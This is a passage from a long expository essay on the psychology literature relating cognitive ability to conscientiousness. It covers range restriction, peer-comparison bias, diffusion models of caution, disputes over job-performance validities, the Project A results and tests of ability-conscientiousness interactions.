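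Selection would explain the same pattern. If employers prefer workers who are able or diligent, people who are neither will be missing from full-time jobs, and the two traits will be negatively correlated among full-time workers. Rammstedt and colleagues tested for range restriction by checking that scores were roughly normally distributed, but this check would miss weak selection. In the example above, selection that shifted the correlation by .06 reduced the variance of each trait by only about 6%.

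If ability has a hidden positive effect on conscientiousness, it should be easiest to detect in people outside full-time work, who have less pressure to compensate for lower ability. The effect should appear as a positive correlation, but Rammstedt and colleagues found no relation in this group. The test is imperfect because many of these people had worked full-time before and may have kept the habits they formed in those jobs.

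Friedrich and Schütz followed pupils over time to see whether their conscientiousness changed in response to their ability. Pupils with better reasoning scores in the fifth grade became less conscientious, relative to their peers, between the ages of about 12 and 15, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. The relation was clearer in boys than in girls. Perceptual speed had no effect overall, but it did have one in boys.

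The effect did not last. Ninth-grade reasoning did not predict changes in conscientiousness between about 15 and 19, when conscientiousness rose most. The simple correlations show the same pattern. Fifth-grade reasoning correlated at −.03 with conscientiousness at 12 or 13, −.11 two years later, and −.05 at 18 or 19. If compensation were a lasting strategy for coping with difficult work, we would expect the effect to grow as exams and jobs approached.

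The study's measure is also narrow. Pupils rated themselves on two statements, one about being thorough in completing tasks and one about being easy-going and inclined to be lazy. Thoroughness is close to carefulness, but these ratings can't separate it from effort. The estimate of how conscientiousness changed with age depended on which items the researchers treated as having the same meaning at each age. When they analysed pupils who left school after the ninth or tenth grade separately from those who stayed, the effect of reasoning was not statistically significant in either group.

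Friedrich and Schütz review studies of older people that point the opposite way. Participants who began with higher ability, or lost less of it, tended to stay more conscientious. Poor health may lower both traits at that age, so these findings do not refute compensation among the young. Overall, the evidence supports a modest compensation effect in early adolescence and perhaps some effect at work, but there is little sign that it is large enough to hide a strong positive relation.

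### Do people judge themselves against their peers?

A software engineer who is asked whether she is organised may compare herself with other software engineers. If abler people really are more conscientious, and people mostly know others of similar ability, abler people will rate themselves against a higher standard. Self-ratings would then understate the difference that the researcher is trying to measure.

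Suppose the true correlation between ability and conscientiousness is .20. Someone one standard deviation above average in ability can then be expected to be .20 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. If her peers all have the same ability as she does, their average conscientiousness is also .20 above the population's. When she rates herself purely against them, the .20 cancels, and the correlation in the data is zero. More realistically, peers are only partly matched in ability. If their average ability rises by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of hers, their average conscientiousness rises by .10, and the correlation in the data is about .10.

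Under these assumptions, peer comparison could halve a correlation but would not eliminate it. It would also affect openness and neuroticism, which still correlate with intelligence on the same questionnaires. To explain the near-zero correlation for conscientiousness, the effect would have to be much stronger for that trait than for the other two. That is possible, because people compare themselves with peers more when rating "hard-working" or "tidy" than when rating "enjoys poetry", but it would need evidence.

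Peer comparison may also explain some of the evidence for compensation. Most German states sort pupils into different types of school at about age ten, largely by academic performance. An able boy who moves to an academic school may have more diligent classmates there and so rate himself as less thorough, even if he works as hard as before. The pupils' self-ratings can't distinguish this effect from compensation.

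Ratings by other people would help, and they also provide a stricter test of how much error self-ratings contain. Anglim and colleagues cite estimates that self-ratings correlate with other people's ratings at only .32 to .43, and expect the true relations between personality and intelligence to be substantially stronger than the observed ones. If we treat this agreement as the reliability of self-rated conscientiousness, and keep .88 as the reliability of the intelligence tests, the observed correlation of −.02 becomes −.03 to −.04. The same correction would raise the correlation for openness from .17 to between .28 and .32. Even this much error barely changes the correlation for conscientiousness, so only a bias related to ability could conceal a strong one.

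The two largest meta-analyses can't detect such a bias. Anglim and colleagues pooled questionnaires that people mostly fill in about themselves. Stanek and Ones deliberately left recorded behaviour out of *Of Anchors & Sails*. They also left out ratings by other people, because combining them with self-ratings would have muddled the averages, and studies of children under 12, because they wanted to report only on relatively stable traits.

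The best-known study to use other raters found a much stronger relation. In 2011, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues published results on about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in the early 1970s. They combined ratings of the children's self-control between the ages of 3 and 11 from parents, teachers, trained observers and the children themselves. The combined score correlated with IQ at about .44. If ability and conscientiousness were that strongly correlated in adults, only about a fifth of the most able 10% of people would be less conscientious than average.

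There are several reasons not to read the study as showing that self-ratings conceal a relation between conscientiousness and ability in adults. The raters were describing young children's impulsive aggression, restlessness, inattention and lack of persistence, which overlap with adult conscientiousness but leave out much of it, such as orderliness and dutifulness. Teachers know which pupils do well, and may assume that a bright child is also self-controlled. Restless children are also likely to do badly on a long IQ test, whatever their ability. And children mature at different ages, which affects both measures. The study is good evidence that observers see a relation between self-control and ability in childhood, when the traits are still developing. To find out whether self-ratings conceal a similar relation in adults, researchers would need colleagues or spouses to rate a large number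 of adults who had also taken a thorough ability test.

### Do test conditions distort the answers?

If job applicants with higher cognitive ability are better at presenting themselves as conscientious, this would create a positive correlation or hide a negative one. A 2021 meta-analysis by Schilling and colleagues found a correlation of .07 in real and simulated job selection, slightly higher than in other settings.

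Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of .01 in high-stakes settings, mostly job applications, compared with −.01 elsewhere. They suggest that the earlier estimate was higher because it included laboratory studies in which researchers told participants to fake good answers, and counted university entrance exams as intelligence tests. Their high-stakes estimate comes from at least 11 samples and has a 95% confidence interval of about −.05 to .07, so it doesn't rule out Schilling's figure. If abler applicants do exaggerate more, the effect is small.

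In low-stakes studies, participants have little reason to try hard on the ability test, and the conscientious ones may try harder than the rest. That would raise their scores above those of equally able participants, which would also push the correlation upwards. The correlation should then be lower when a job is at stake and nearly everyone makes an effort. Anglim and colleagues found no such drop, though faking could have hidden one by raising the high-stakes correlation. But neither faking nor differences in effort would hide a positive correlation, because both push the measured correlation upwards.

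Differences between men and women matter even less. In the same data, women rated themselves slightly more conscientious than men did (by .12 standard deviations), and men scored slightly higher on the ability tests (by .19). Anglim and colleagues caution against applying the .19 figure to the general population, since few of the samples were representative. Together the two differences would contribute about −.006 to the correlation, and adjusting for sex changed it by less than .01.

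### Is careful behaviour related to ability?

Some researchers avoid ratings and give people tasks that require self-control. *Same But Different* (Malanchini, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2018) defines self-regulation as the ability to control one's behaviour and internal states despite conflict, distraction or impulse. Psychologists measure it in several ways, and the results are less consistent with independence than the questionnaire results are.

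One common task measures delay discounting, which is how much less people value a reward if they have to wait for it. A researcher offers a series of choices, such as $50 today or $100 in 30 days, and fits a curve to the answers:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person today, A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and k is the person's discount rate. Someone with a k of .05 values the delayed $100 at $40 and takes the $50. Someone with a k of .01 values it at about $77 and waits. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray pooled 24 studies in 2008 and found that discounting correlated with intelligence at −.23, so more intelligent people tended to be more willing to wait. This correlation is about as strong as the one between openness and intelligence.

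Patience about money is only loosely related to carefulness, since a patient investor may still send out unchecked work. Deciding whether to wait also takes some ability, because the person has to compare amounts and keep a future reward in mind. And abler people may have more savings, which makes waiting easier. The study is evidence that ability is related to one kind of self-control, but it doesn't show whether able people check their work.

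Cognitive reflection seems closer. In 2005, Shane Frederick published a three-question test in which each question has an appealing wrong answer. The best-known question is how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Scores correlated at more than .40 with two measures of ability, a short intelligence test and the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

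This is weaker evidence than it looks that able people think before they answer, because the score mixes care with ability. Getting the answer right usually means suspecting that 10 cents is wrong and then doing the algebra to find 5 cents. Someone who carefully rereads the question but can't solve it gets the same score as someone who blurts out 10 cents, and someone quick at arithmetic may see 5 cents straight away without being cautious. The score would therefore correlate with intelligence even if abler people were no more cautious than anyone else.

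Laboratory tests of executive function, the mental processes that direct attention and action, have a similar problem. In the Stroop task, for example, participants name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In 2006, Naomi Friedman, Akira Miyake and colleagues separated three of these processes in young adults: updating what is in working memory, switching between tasks, and inhibiting an automatic response. Updating was strongly related to intelligence, but inhibition and switching were not after the researchers accounted for the overlap between the three. Inhibition is the closest of the three to holding back before acting.

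Executive function tasks also correlate only weakly with self-rated self-control, at about .10 in a 2011 meta-analysis by Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern. A correlation between intelligence and performance on such a task is therefore weak evidence about the habits that questionnaires cover. It may reflect what people can do when a researcher is timing them rather than what they usually do.

### Separating caution from speed

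A person who makes few mistakes may be careful, able, or both. Diffusion models, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, separate carefulness from ability by using response times as well as errors. They apply to quick decisions between two options, such as whether a screen shows more or fewer than 50 dots.

The model treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The total moves up when the evidence favours one answer and down when it favours the other, and the person responds when it reaches an upper or a lower threshold. Three quantities matter most:

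- The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct answer. It is higher for people who extract information from the screen more efficiently, and for easier questions.
- The distance between the thresholds, *a*, represents response caution. Someone who wants more evidence before answering has a larger *a*.
- Non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the dots and pressing the key.

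If the evidence starts halfway between the thresholds and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−va)). The average decision time, excluding non-decision time, is (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2), where tanh(va / 2) rises from 0 towards 1 as va increases from 0. The table applies these formulas to four people.

| Drift rate | Distance between thresholds | Correct answers | Average decision time |
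|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 seconds |

Doubling either the drift rate or the caution raises accuracy from 73% to 88%, so a researcher who counted only mistakes could not tell the efficient person from the cautious one. But the cautious person takes four times as long to decide as the efficient one. Researchers therefore estimate each participant's drift rate and caution from the full distribution of response times for correct and incorrect answers.

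Ratcliff, Anjali Thapar and Gail McKoon used the model in 2010 to compare people with IQs from 83 to 146 on three tasks: judging the number of items on a screen, recognising words they had seen before, and telling words from non-words. People with higher IQs had much higher drift rates, meaning they made better use of the evidence at each moment. IQ had little to do with the distance between the thresholds, which is how much evidence people required before answering. That distance varied more with age, as older people tended to wait for more evidence.

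This is the behavioural result most relevant to carefulness, because it measures caution separately from competence. It fits the near-zero correlations for deliberation and prudence, which come from an entirely different method. But the decisions take about a second and have no serious consequences, and people can change their thresholds when a researcher asks them to be faster or more accurate. Caution in these tasks may therefore not predict everyday carefulness, such as rereading a contract.

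These objections leave room for at most a weak relation between ability and self-rated conscientiousness. Loose selection could hide a correlation of about .06, and peer comparison could halve whatever remained, so a true correlation of around .10 is hard to exclude. Hiding a correlation of .30 would take much stronger distortions than anyone has demonstrated. Independence holds less well for behaviour measured in tests. People with higher ability wait longer for rewards and more often avoid tempting wrong answers, though they don't seem to require more evidence before they respond.

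The model also explains why ability can look like care to someone who sees only the results. If two people have the same thresholds, and so are equally cautious, but one has twice the drift rate of the other, she makes mistakes 12% of the time and the other person 27%. An employer who judged carefulness by errors would conclude that the abler person was more careful. To compare their carefulness, the employer would have to see how long each spent checking, or give them work that each found equally hard.

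## What does each add to the prediction of job performance?

Employers use ability tests and conscientiousness questionnaires to choose among applicants, so psychologists have studied for decades how well each predicts job performance. In a typical study, employees take a test, their supervisors rate their work, and researchers calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is called the test's validity. Because ability and conscientiousness are almost uncorrelated, using both should predict performance better than using either alone. The size of the improvement depends on the validity of each measure, and published estimates of validity for general mental ability tests differ by a factor of more than two.

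### The older estimates

In a 1998 article cited more than 6,500 times by 2023, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised the validity of 19 selection methods, meaning how strongly each correlates with job performance. They put the validity of general mental ability at .51 and that of conscientiousness at .31. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, someone above average in ability would have a 67% chance of being an above-average performer, compared with 60% for someone above average in conscientiousness.

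These figures include large corrections. The .51 comes from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service had tested in hundreds of studies. The average observed validity in jobs of medium complexity was .28, and Hunter made two corrections that raised it to .51.

One correction is for error in the supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at only about .60 (some estimates are as low as .52), so researchers use .60 as the reliability of the ratings. Dividing the correlation of .28 by √.60 gives .36. Researchers don't correct for error in the ability test, because an employer has to use the test as it is.

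The other correction deals with range restriction, since hiring people on their ability narrows its range among employees and shrinks its correlation with their performance. To undo this, researchers divide the standard deviation of the applicants' scores by that of the employees' scores. They call the ratio U and apply this formula:

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Hunter used a U of 1.5. Putting that and .36 into the formula gives about .50, within .01 of the figure he published.

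### Why the range correction may be too large

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, accept the formula but argue that researchers have used values of U that are far too high.

The problem starts with meta-analysts taking U from predictive studies and applying it to all studies. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later compare the scores with performance, so they know how much the applicants' scores varied and can calculate U. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job. They usually can't calculate U because they have no applicants' scores, which is why meta-analysts relied on the predictive studies.

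But about 80% of the studies are concurrent, and in those the employer almost never hired people on the test in question. The employer may have used an interview instead. Hiring on an interview narrows the range of ability only to the extent that able people do better in interviews. If *c* is the correlation between the test and whatever the employer used, and *k* is the fraction of variance that remains in the employer's measure after hiring, then:

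U = 1 / √(1 − c²(1 − k))

Hiring the top half leaves about 36% of the variance, and hiring the top tenth leaves about 17%.

| Correlation between the test and the employer's basis for hiring | U if the employer hires the top half | U if the employer hires the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the test alone) | 1.66 | 2.43 |
| .90 | 1.44 | 1.75 |
| .70 | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| .50 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| .30 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

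The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were about .50, and interviews correlate with ability at .30 to .38. With correlations of that size, U is at most 1.12. For Hunter's 1.5 to be right, the basis for hiring would have to correlate with the test at about .93 if employers hired the top half of applicants, or .82 if they hired the top tenth. Most of the firms would already have to have been using a very similar ability test. A later set of 264 studies with the same battery had a U of only 1.06.

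Some meta-analysts inferred U from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that the employer selected on the test alone. This can overstate U. For example, 174 American colleges and universities offered places to 62% of applicants on average. If they had selected only on the SAT entrance exam, that rate would imply a U of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

Sackett and colleagues corrected only for error in the ratings when they had no trustworthy value of U, because they preferred a slight underestimate to a large overestimate. The resulting validities for ability were .32 in the older studies of the American battery, .27 in the newer ones, .40 in a European meta-analysis and .28 in a British one. Their average, weighted by sample size, is .31. The European figure had previously been .62, although 78% of the studies behind it had tested current employees.

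They treated conscientiousness the same way and arrived at .19, from four sets of studies with estimates from .14 to .27. Their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists .21 instead, a difference too small to matter here. Publication bias may matter more. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, estimate that the reported validity is about .06 too high, mainly because small correlations are missing from the journals. That would reduce .19 to about .13.

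The revision lowers both validities by nearly the same proportion, so the validity of ability is still about 1.6 times that of conscientiousness, as it was in the 1998 summary.

### The critics' replies

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation Against Correcting* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) describes conditions in which range restriction has a substantial effect in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but they think it requires both a correlation above .70 between the test and the original basis for hiring and an employer who hires a tenth of applicants or fewer. They don't believe that the average study met those conditions.

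Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that this should be settled by measurement. The manual of the American battery reports the standard deviation of scores in every sample. Hunter used those figures, and Ones and Viswesvaran's quick analysis appears to confirm his correction. They add that hiring isn't the only thing that narrows the range of ability in a workforce, since companies also dismiss weak employees and promote strong ones, and the best applicants may turn down the offer.

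Much of this disagreement is about whom to compare the employees with. Hunter compared them with the whole working population, while Sackett and colleagues want to compare them with the people who applied for the same job. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability, so those in any one occupation resemble each other in ability even if no employer tested them. He regards this as a reason to correct for range restriction. But much of the sorting happens before anyone applies, and an employer can only choose among applicants. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, identify using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools as a source of overestimates.

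The wider comparison is still useful for someone who wants to know how much ability matters to the work itself. The .51 would be a reasonable answer to that question if Hunter's standard deviations are right.

The choice of comparison group explains only part of the gap. Ones and Viswesvaran cite evidence that scores vary only about 10% less among applicants than in the working population, and they suggest reducing the correction accordingly. That would lower U from 1.5 to 1.35 and the validity from about .50 to .46, still well above .31. The rest of the gap depends on whether the employees' scores varied as little as Hunter reported. The later studies, with a U of 1.06, suggest that scores varied more than that, at least in some periods.

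Critics also object that the two headline figures cover different jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's .51 applies to jobs of medium complexity, while the .31 covers all jobs, including simple ones in which ability matters less. This explains only a little of the gap, because the observed validity in the older American studies was .28 for medium-complexity jobs and .25 for all jobs.

Ability tests have predicted job performance even less well in recent research. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average observed validity is .16, or .22 after correction for error in the ratings and, in the predictive studies only, for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues suggest that validity may have fallen because manufacturing jobs have become rarer and supervisors now pay more attention to teamwork.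 Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the set of studies is biased. By 2000 most psychologists already accepted that ability predicts performance, so researchers may have published mainly surprising results or studies that promoted a new kind of test.

In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen (2023) welcomes the lower estimates but calls it dubious to use corrected validities for selection at all. In September 2025, six of the critics jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, which defends using the tests in hiring and admissions. Because the dispute is still open, it makes sense to check any conclusion about the two traits against a range of validities.

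### Adding conscientiousness to ability

Suppose an employer combines the two scores in whatever proportion best predicts performance. The correlation between the combined score and performance is the multiple correlation, R. If r₁ and r₂ are the two validities and r₁₂ is the correlation between the predictors, then:

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)]

If cognitive ability (validity .31) and conscientiousness (validity .19) are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to √(.31² + .19²), which is .364. Adding conscientiousness to cognitive ability therefore raises the validity by .054. The table shows what happens if the two traits are correlated.

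| Correlation between ability and conscientiousness | Multiple correlation | Gain over ability alone |
|---|---|---|
| −.02 | .367 | .057 |
| .00 | .364 | .054 |
| .10 | .349 | .039 |
| .30 | .326 | .016 |
| .50 | .313 | .003 |

If conscientiousness and cognitive ability correlated at .50, an employer who already had applicants' ability scores would learn almost nothing more about their future performance from a conscientiousness questionnaire. But the two largest meta-analyses found correlations near zero, so almost all of the questionnaire's information about performance is new. If the employer hired the top tenth of applicants, their expected performance would be .54 standard deviations above the applicants' average using the ability test alone, and .64 using both measures.

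The benefit doesn't depend on which side is right about ability. The next table assumes a correlation of zero between the traits.

| Source of the validities | Ability | Conscientiousness | Multiple correlation | Gain over ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | .51 | .31 | .60 | .09 |
| Ability with the reduced range correction | .46 | .19 | .50 | .04 |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | .31 | .19 | .36 | .05 |
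| The same, with conscientiousness adjusted for publication bias | .31 | .13 | .34 | .03 |
| Ability in studies from this century | .22 | .19 | .29 | .07 |

The calculation of these gains assumes the zero correlation, so they are not further proof that the traits are separate. The validities do rule out the possibility that the correlation is zero because the conscientiousness questionnaire measures nothing, since such a questionnaire wouldn't predict what supervisors think of people's work.

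The validity of both predictors varies a lot across settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of .15 for conscientiousness. With their later mean of .21, the lower end of the 80% credibility interval is .02, so in some jobs conscientiousness scores barely predict performance. The lower end for ability is .13.

Conscientiousness also looks less useful when an employer has other information. In the follow-up article, Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for six selection methods used together. Structured interviews had the largest weight (.39), followed by integrity tests (.28), biographical data (.26) and ability (.23). Conscientiousness had a weight of −.04. Integrity tests ask about honesty, dependability and attitudes to rules, so they overlap with measures of conscientiousness. Conscientiousness adds little here mainly because the other methods already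 assess a person's character and record, so the result is weak evidence about whether ability could replace it.

Ability tests are partly replaceable in the same way. Without them, the validity of the six-method combination falls from .61 to .56. With the older validity estimates, it would have fallen from .66 to .46. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024) found, across many combinations of these methods, that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity. An interview or a record of past achievements already reflects some of a person's ability. Incremental validity therefore depends on what the employer already knows, and a small gain doesn't mean that a trait is unimportant.

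### Different jobs, different outcomes

Supervisors' overall ratings combine different aspects of performance, such as solving hard problems, turning up on time and being pleasant to work with. If cognitive ability and conscientiousness are different qualities, they should matter for different parts of the job, and perhaps in different kinds of job.

Wilmot and Ones combined 92 meta-analyses on how conscientiousness relates to 175 work-related variables, including performance, leadership, job satisfaction and success in training. The relation was desirable for 98% of the variables, and the average correlation was .20. Some of the strongest relations were with motivation, commitment, persistence and avoiding behaviour that harms the organisation. Avoiding harmful behaviour is the closest of these to carefulness, though it involves restraint more than checking one's work.

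They also found that conscientiousness predicts performance less well in highly complex jobs than in simple or moderately complex ones. One possible reason is that conscientious people do best where goals are clear and the work is predictable, whereas a complex job may require people to abandon a plan halfway through or decide which rules to ignore.

Cognitive ability, by contrast, predicts performance better in more complex jobs. Hunter's estimates of its validity ran from .23 in the simplest jobs to .58 in professional and managerial work. These estimates include the disputed range correction, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact values. If a single quality lay behind both traits, it would be hard to explain why ability becomes more useful as work gets harder while conscientiousness becomes less useful.

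Employers have the most reason to select on ability in complex jobs, but doing so does nothing to select for conscientiousness. Carelessness may still do serious harm in these jobs, even though conscientiousness predicts performance less well in them. A correlation gives equal weight to ordinary differences in performance, and one serious lapse may hardly affect a surgeon's average rating.

### The crossed pattern in Project A

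Project A, a large US Army research programme in the 1980s, separated the parts of performance more thoroughly than most studies. Researchers gave soldiers in nine jobs ability tests and a temperament questionnaire. They then measured performance with hands-on tests, in which soldiers carried out tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer marked each step on a checklist. They also used written tests of job knowledge, ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers, and administrative records, including disciplinary actions.

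Jeffrey McHenry and colleagues published the main results in 1990. The table gives the correlations of ability and temperament with five parts of performance, after correction for range restriction.

| Part of performance | General mental ability | Temperament |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical proficiency | .63 | .26 |
| General soldiering proficiency | .65 | .25 |
| Effort and leadership | .31 | .33 |
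| Personal discipline | .16 | .32 |
| Physical fitness and military bearing | .20 | .37 |

Ability predicted whether soldiers could do the technical work much better than temperament did, but temperament was the better predictor of discipline and slightly better for effort and leadership. If the Army had raised its recruits' average ability by one standard deviation, it could have expected technical proficiency to rise by .63 standard deviations and discipline by only .16.

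The range correction makes a large difference, but it is easier to defend here than in most civilian studies because the Army selects recruits with its own ability test. Before correction, the correlation between ability and general soldiering proficiency was .47, according to *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, a reply to Sackett and colleagues.

Ability correlates 2.4 times as strongly as temperament with core technical proficiency (.63 / .26), but only half as strongly with discipline (.16 / .32). This crossed pattern is stronger evidence that the two are separate than a correlation of zero between them would be. A single quality, such as general excellence as a soldier, could not produce both ratios. If the ability tests simply measured that quality better than the questionnaire did, ability would be the better predictor of every part of performance,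 and by the same factor each time.

Random measurement error can't explain the pattern either. Error in the questionnaire would lower all the temperament correlations by the same proportion, and error in the discipline scores would do the same to both correlations with discipline. Neither would turn the weaker predictor into the stronger one. A correlation of zero between the traits is easier to explain away, since selection or two opposing influences could produce it. The crossed pattern could appear even if the traits correlated at .50.

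For the same reason, Project A can't be used to estimate how often the two qualities occur in the same person. It shows that soldiers need at least two qualities to do well at everything, and the meta-analyses of correlations suggest that having one barely predicts having the other. The temperament questionnaire also covered more than conscientiousness. Besides dependability and the drive to achieve, it measured emotional adjustment and physical condition, which probably helps explain its correlation of .37 with fitness and bearing. Of the questionnaire's scales, those for dependability best predicted discipline.

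The more serious objection is that the Army measured technical performance with tests, but discipline with ratings and records of everyday conduct. Ability tests may predict other tests well, and questionnaires about habits may predict ratings of habits, regardless of which part of performance is measured. Consistent with this, the commentary on general mental ability reports that in an earlier meta-analysis, reasoning tests predicted scores on work simulations much better than they predicted supervisors' ratings. In Project A itself, ability correlated at only .15 with a general factor in the ratings.

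Part of the crossing therefore probably reflects the mismatch between maximal performance and typical behaviour, so the .63 is a poor guide to a soldier's everyday technical work. The disciplinary records show what soldiers usually do, and they depend less on a supervisor's general impression than ratings do. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, another commentary on the dispute, recommends matching each predictor to the outcome it should affect, using verbal and mathematical skills to predict technical performance and conscientiousness to predict misconduct. An employer who followed this advice would not expect one overall rating to show whether an able employee is also careful.

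## Does high ability make up for low conscientiousness?

About half of the people in the top tenth for cognitive ability are below average in conscientiousness. How much harm this does depends on whether their ability makes up for it. A very able electrician who rarely double-checks her work might still have few accidents, because she can foresee which mistakes would be dangerous. If ability generally protects people in this way, employers could prevent accidents by hiring on ability alone, even though the two traits are uncorrelated. Otherwise, hiring on ability would do little to reduce the harm from carelessness.

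### Three ways the traits could combine

To find out, researchers predict performance from the two traits and from their product:

performance = b₁ × ability + b₂ × conscientiousness + b₃ × ability × conscientiousness

All scores are in standard deviations from the average. One more standard deviation of conscientiousness changes a person's expected performance by b₂ + b₃ × ability. This effect increases with ability if b₃ is positive and decreases with ability if b₃ is negative.

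- In an additive model, b₃ is zero. Each trait helps by a fixed amount, whatever the person's level of the other.
- In a multiplicative model, b₃ is positive. Each trait is worth little without the other, so a brilliant person who makes no effort achieves little.
- In a compensatory model, b₃ is negative. High ability reduces or removes the cost of low conscientiousness.

The table shows expected performance when b₁ is .30 and b₂ is .20, close to the validities that Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022, and when b₃ is 0, .20 or −.20. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average.

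| Person | Additive | Multiplicative | Compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability, high conscientiousness | .50 | .70 | .30 |
| High ability, low conscientiousness | .10 | −.10 | .30 |
| Low ability, high conscientiousness | −.10 | −.30 | .10 |
| Low ability, low conscientiousness | −.50 | −.30 | −.70 |

In the additive model, an able person with low conscientiousness still performs slightly better than average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) calls the additive model compensatory for this reason. But low conscientiousness lowers the able person's performance as much as anyone else's (.40). That loss disappears only in the last column, which is what "compensatory" means in *The Interaction between Conscientiousness and General Mental Ability* (Harris-Watson, Kung and colleagues).

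The difference matters most for accidents. Good work on other days can raise an employee's average rating, but it can't undo an injury. If the additive model is right, able people who are careless are still more dangerous than those who are careful.

We can also use the model to work out how large an interaction to look for. If the traits are uncorrelated and each follows a bell curve, their product explains b₃² of the variance in performance, which is 4% in the example. If the interaction explains only 0.5%, b₃ is about −.07, and ability would have to be almost three standard deviations above average to cancel the disadvantage of low conscientiousness. Only about one person in 500 is that able.

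### Tests on job performance

Psychologists long expected the multiplicative model to be right. Victor Vroom's expectancy theory of 1964, for example, treats performance as the product of ability and motivation, because ability only helps people who apply it. When researchers began using personality traits to measure motivation, they looked for the same interaction.

Sackett, Gruys and Ellingson (1998), in *Ability-personality interactions when predicting job performance*, searched four data sets, including Project A's, for interactions between ability and personality. The personality measures included dependability and the need for achievement. Significant interactions appeared no more often than chance would produce, which is about one test in 20 at the usual significance threshold.

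Mount, Barrick and Strauss (1999), in *The joint relationship of conscientiousness and ability with performance*, objected that earlier researchers had measured only parts of conscientiousness. They tested the whole trait and also found that ability did not change its relation to performance. But Perry, Hunter and colleagues (2010), in *P = f (Conscientiousness × Ability)*, studied two samples of customer service representatives and found that one facet of conscientiousness, the drive to achieve, interacted with ability in predicting how well they did their core tasks. Broad conscientiousness and the other five facets did not interact with ability.

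Van Iddekinge and colleagues carried out the largest test of the interaction between ability and motivation. No published study reported all the statistics they needed, so they asked the original researchers for raw data or new analyses, and got enough to test 40 samples with 8,507 people. After they corrected for measurement error and range restriction, ability accounted for 60.1% of the explained variance in performance, motivation for 30.5% and the interaction for 9.4%. In the 19 samples that covered performance in actual jobs, rather than training or laboratory tasks, the interaction accounted for 17.0%.

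Even these modest shares probably exaggerate the interaction. Adding a variable of pure noise to a regression would raise the explained variance by about .004 on average in samples of this size. Before correction, the interaction raised the multiple correlation from .37 to .38, a gain of about .0075 in explained variance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that the interaction's share was larger in published studies (12.2%) than in unpublished ones (2.0%).

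The shares also don't show the direction of the interaction. In 23 of 67 analyses, ability predicted performance noticeably better among highly motivated people, as the multiplicative model implies. In 17, it predicted performance noticeably less well among them, as the compensatory model implies, and in 27 there was little difference. On average, one standard deviation of ability raised performance by .22 among people with low motivation and .25 among those with high motivation. That implies a b₃ of about .015, so ability did not reduce the value of effort.

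Van Iddekinge and colleagues found good evidence that ability and effort have additive effects on performance, but their evidence about care is weaker. They left out broad conscientiousness because facets such as dependability and order have less to do with motivation. Their measures covered achievement motivation, work drive, goals and time spent on a task, which are closer to effort than to care.

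Their use of regression led to a further dispute, in which Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues answered their critics in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*. One limitation of the method is easy to show. Suppose performance really is ability multiplied by effort, and both have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If *a* and *e* are a person's distances from the two averages, then:

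(5 + a) × (5 + e) = 25 + 5a + 5e + ae

The variances of the last three terms are 25, 25 and 1. The interaction therefore explains only 1/51, or 2%, of the variance, even though someone who made no effort would achieve nothing. Regression describes the range of people in the sample well, but it provides little information about people at the extremes, whom employers rarely hire. A near-additive result in ordinary workforces therefore doesn't show that ability would be useful to someone with no conscientiousness.

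### Can able people be too conscientious?

Harris-Watson, Kung and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed a compensatory interaction because they looked for a multiplicative one. They tested four groups of employees: 300 junior and middle managers at a consumer goods company, 261 manufacturing workers, 1,413 retail managers, and 948 food service and retail workers. They also added squared terms to the regression so that the benefit of conscientiousness could level off or reverse. All groups except the manufacturing workers showed a significant interaction, which explained 0.5% to 1.6% of the variance in task performance.

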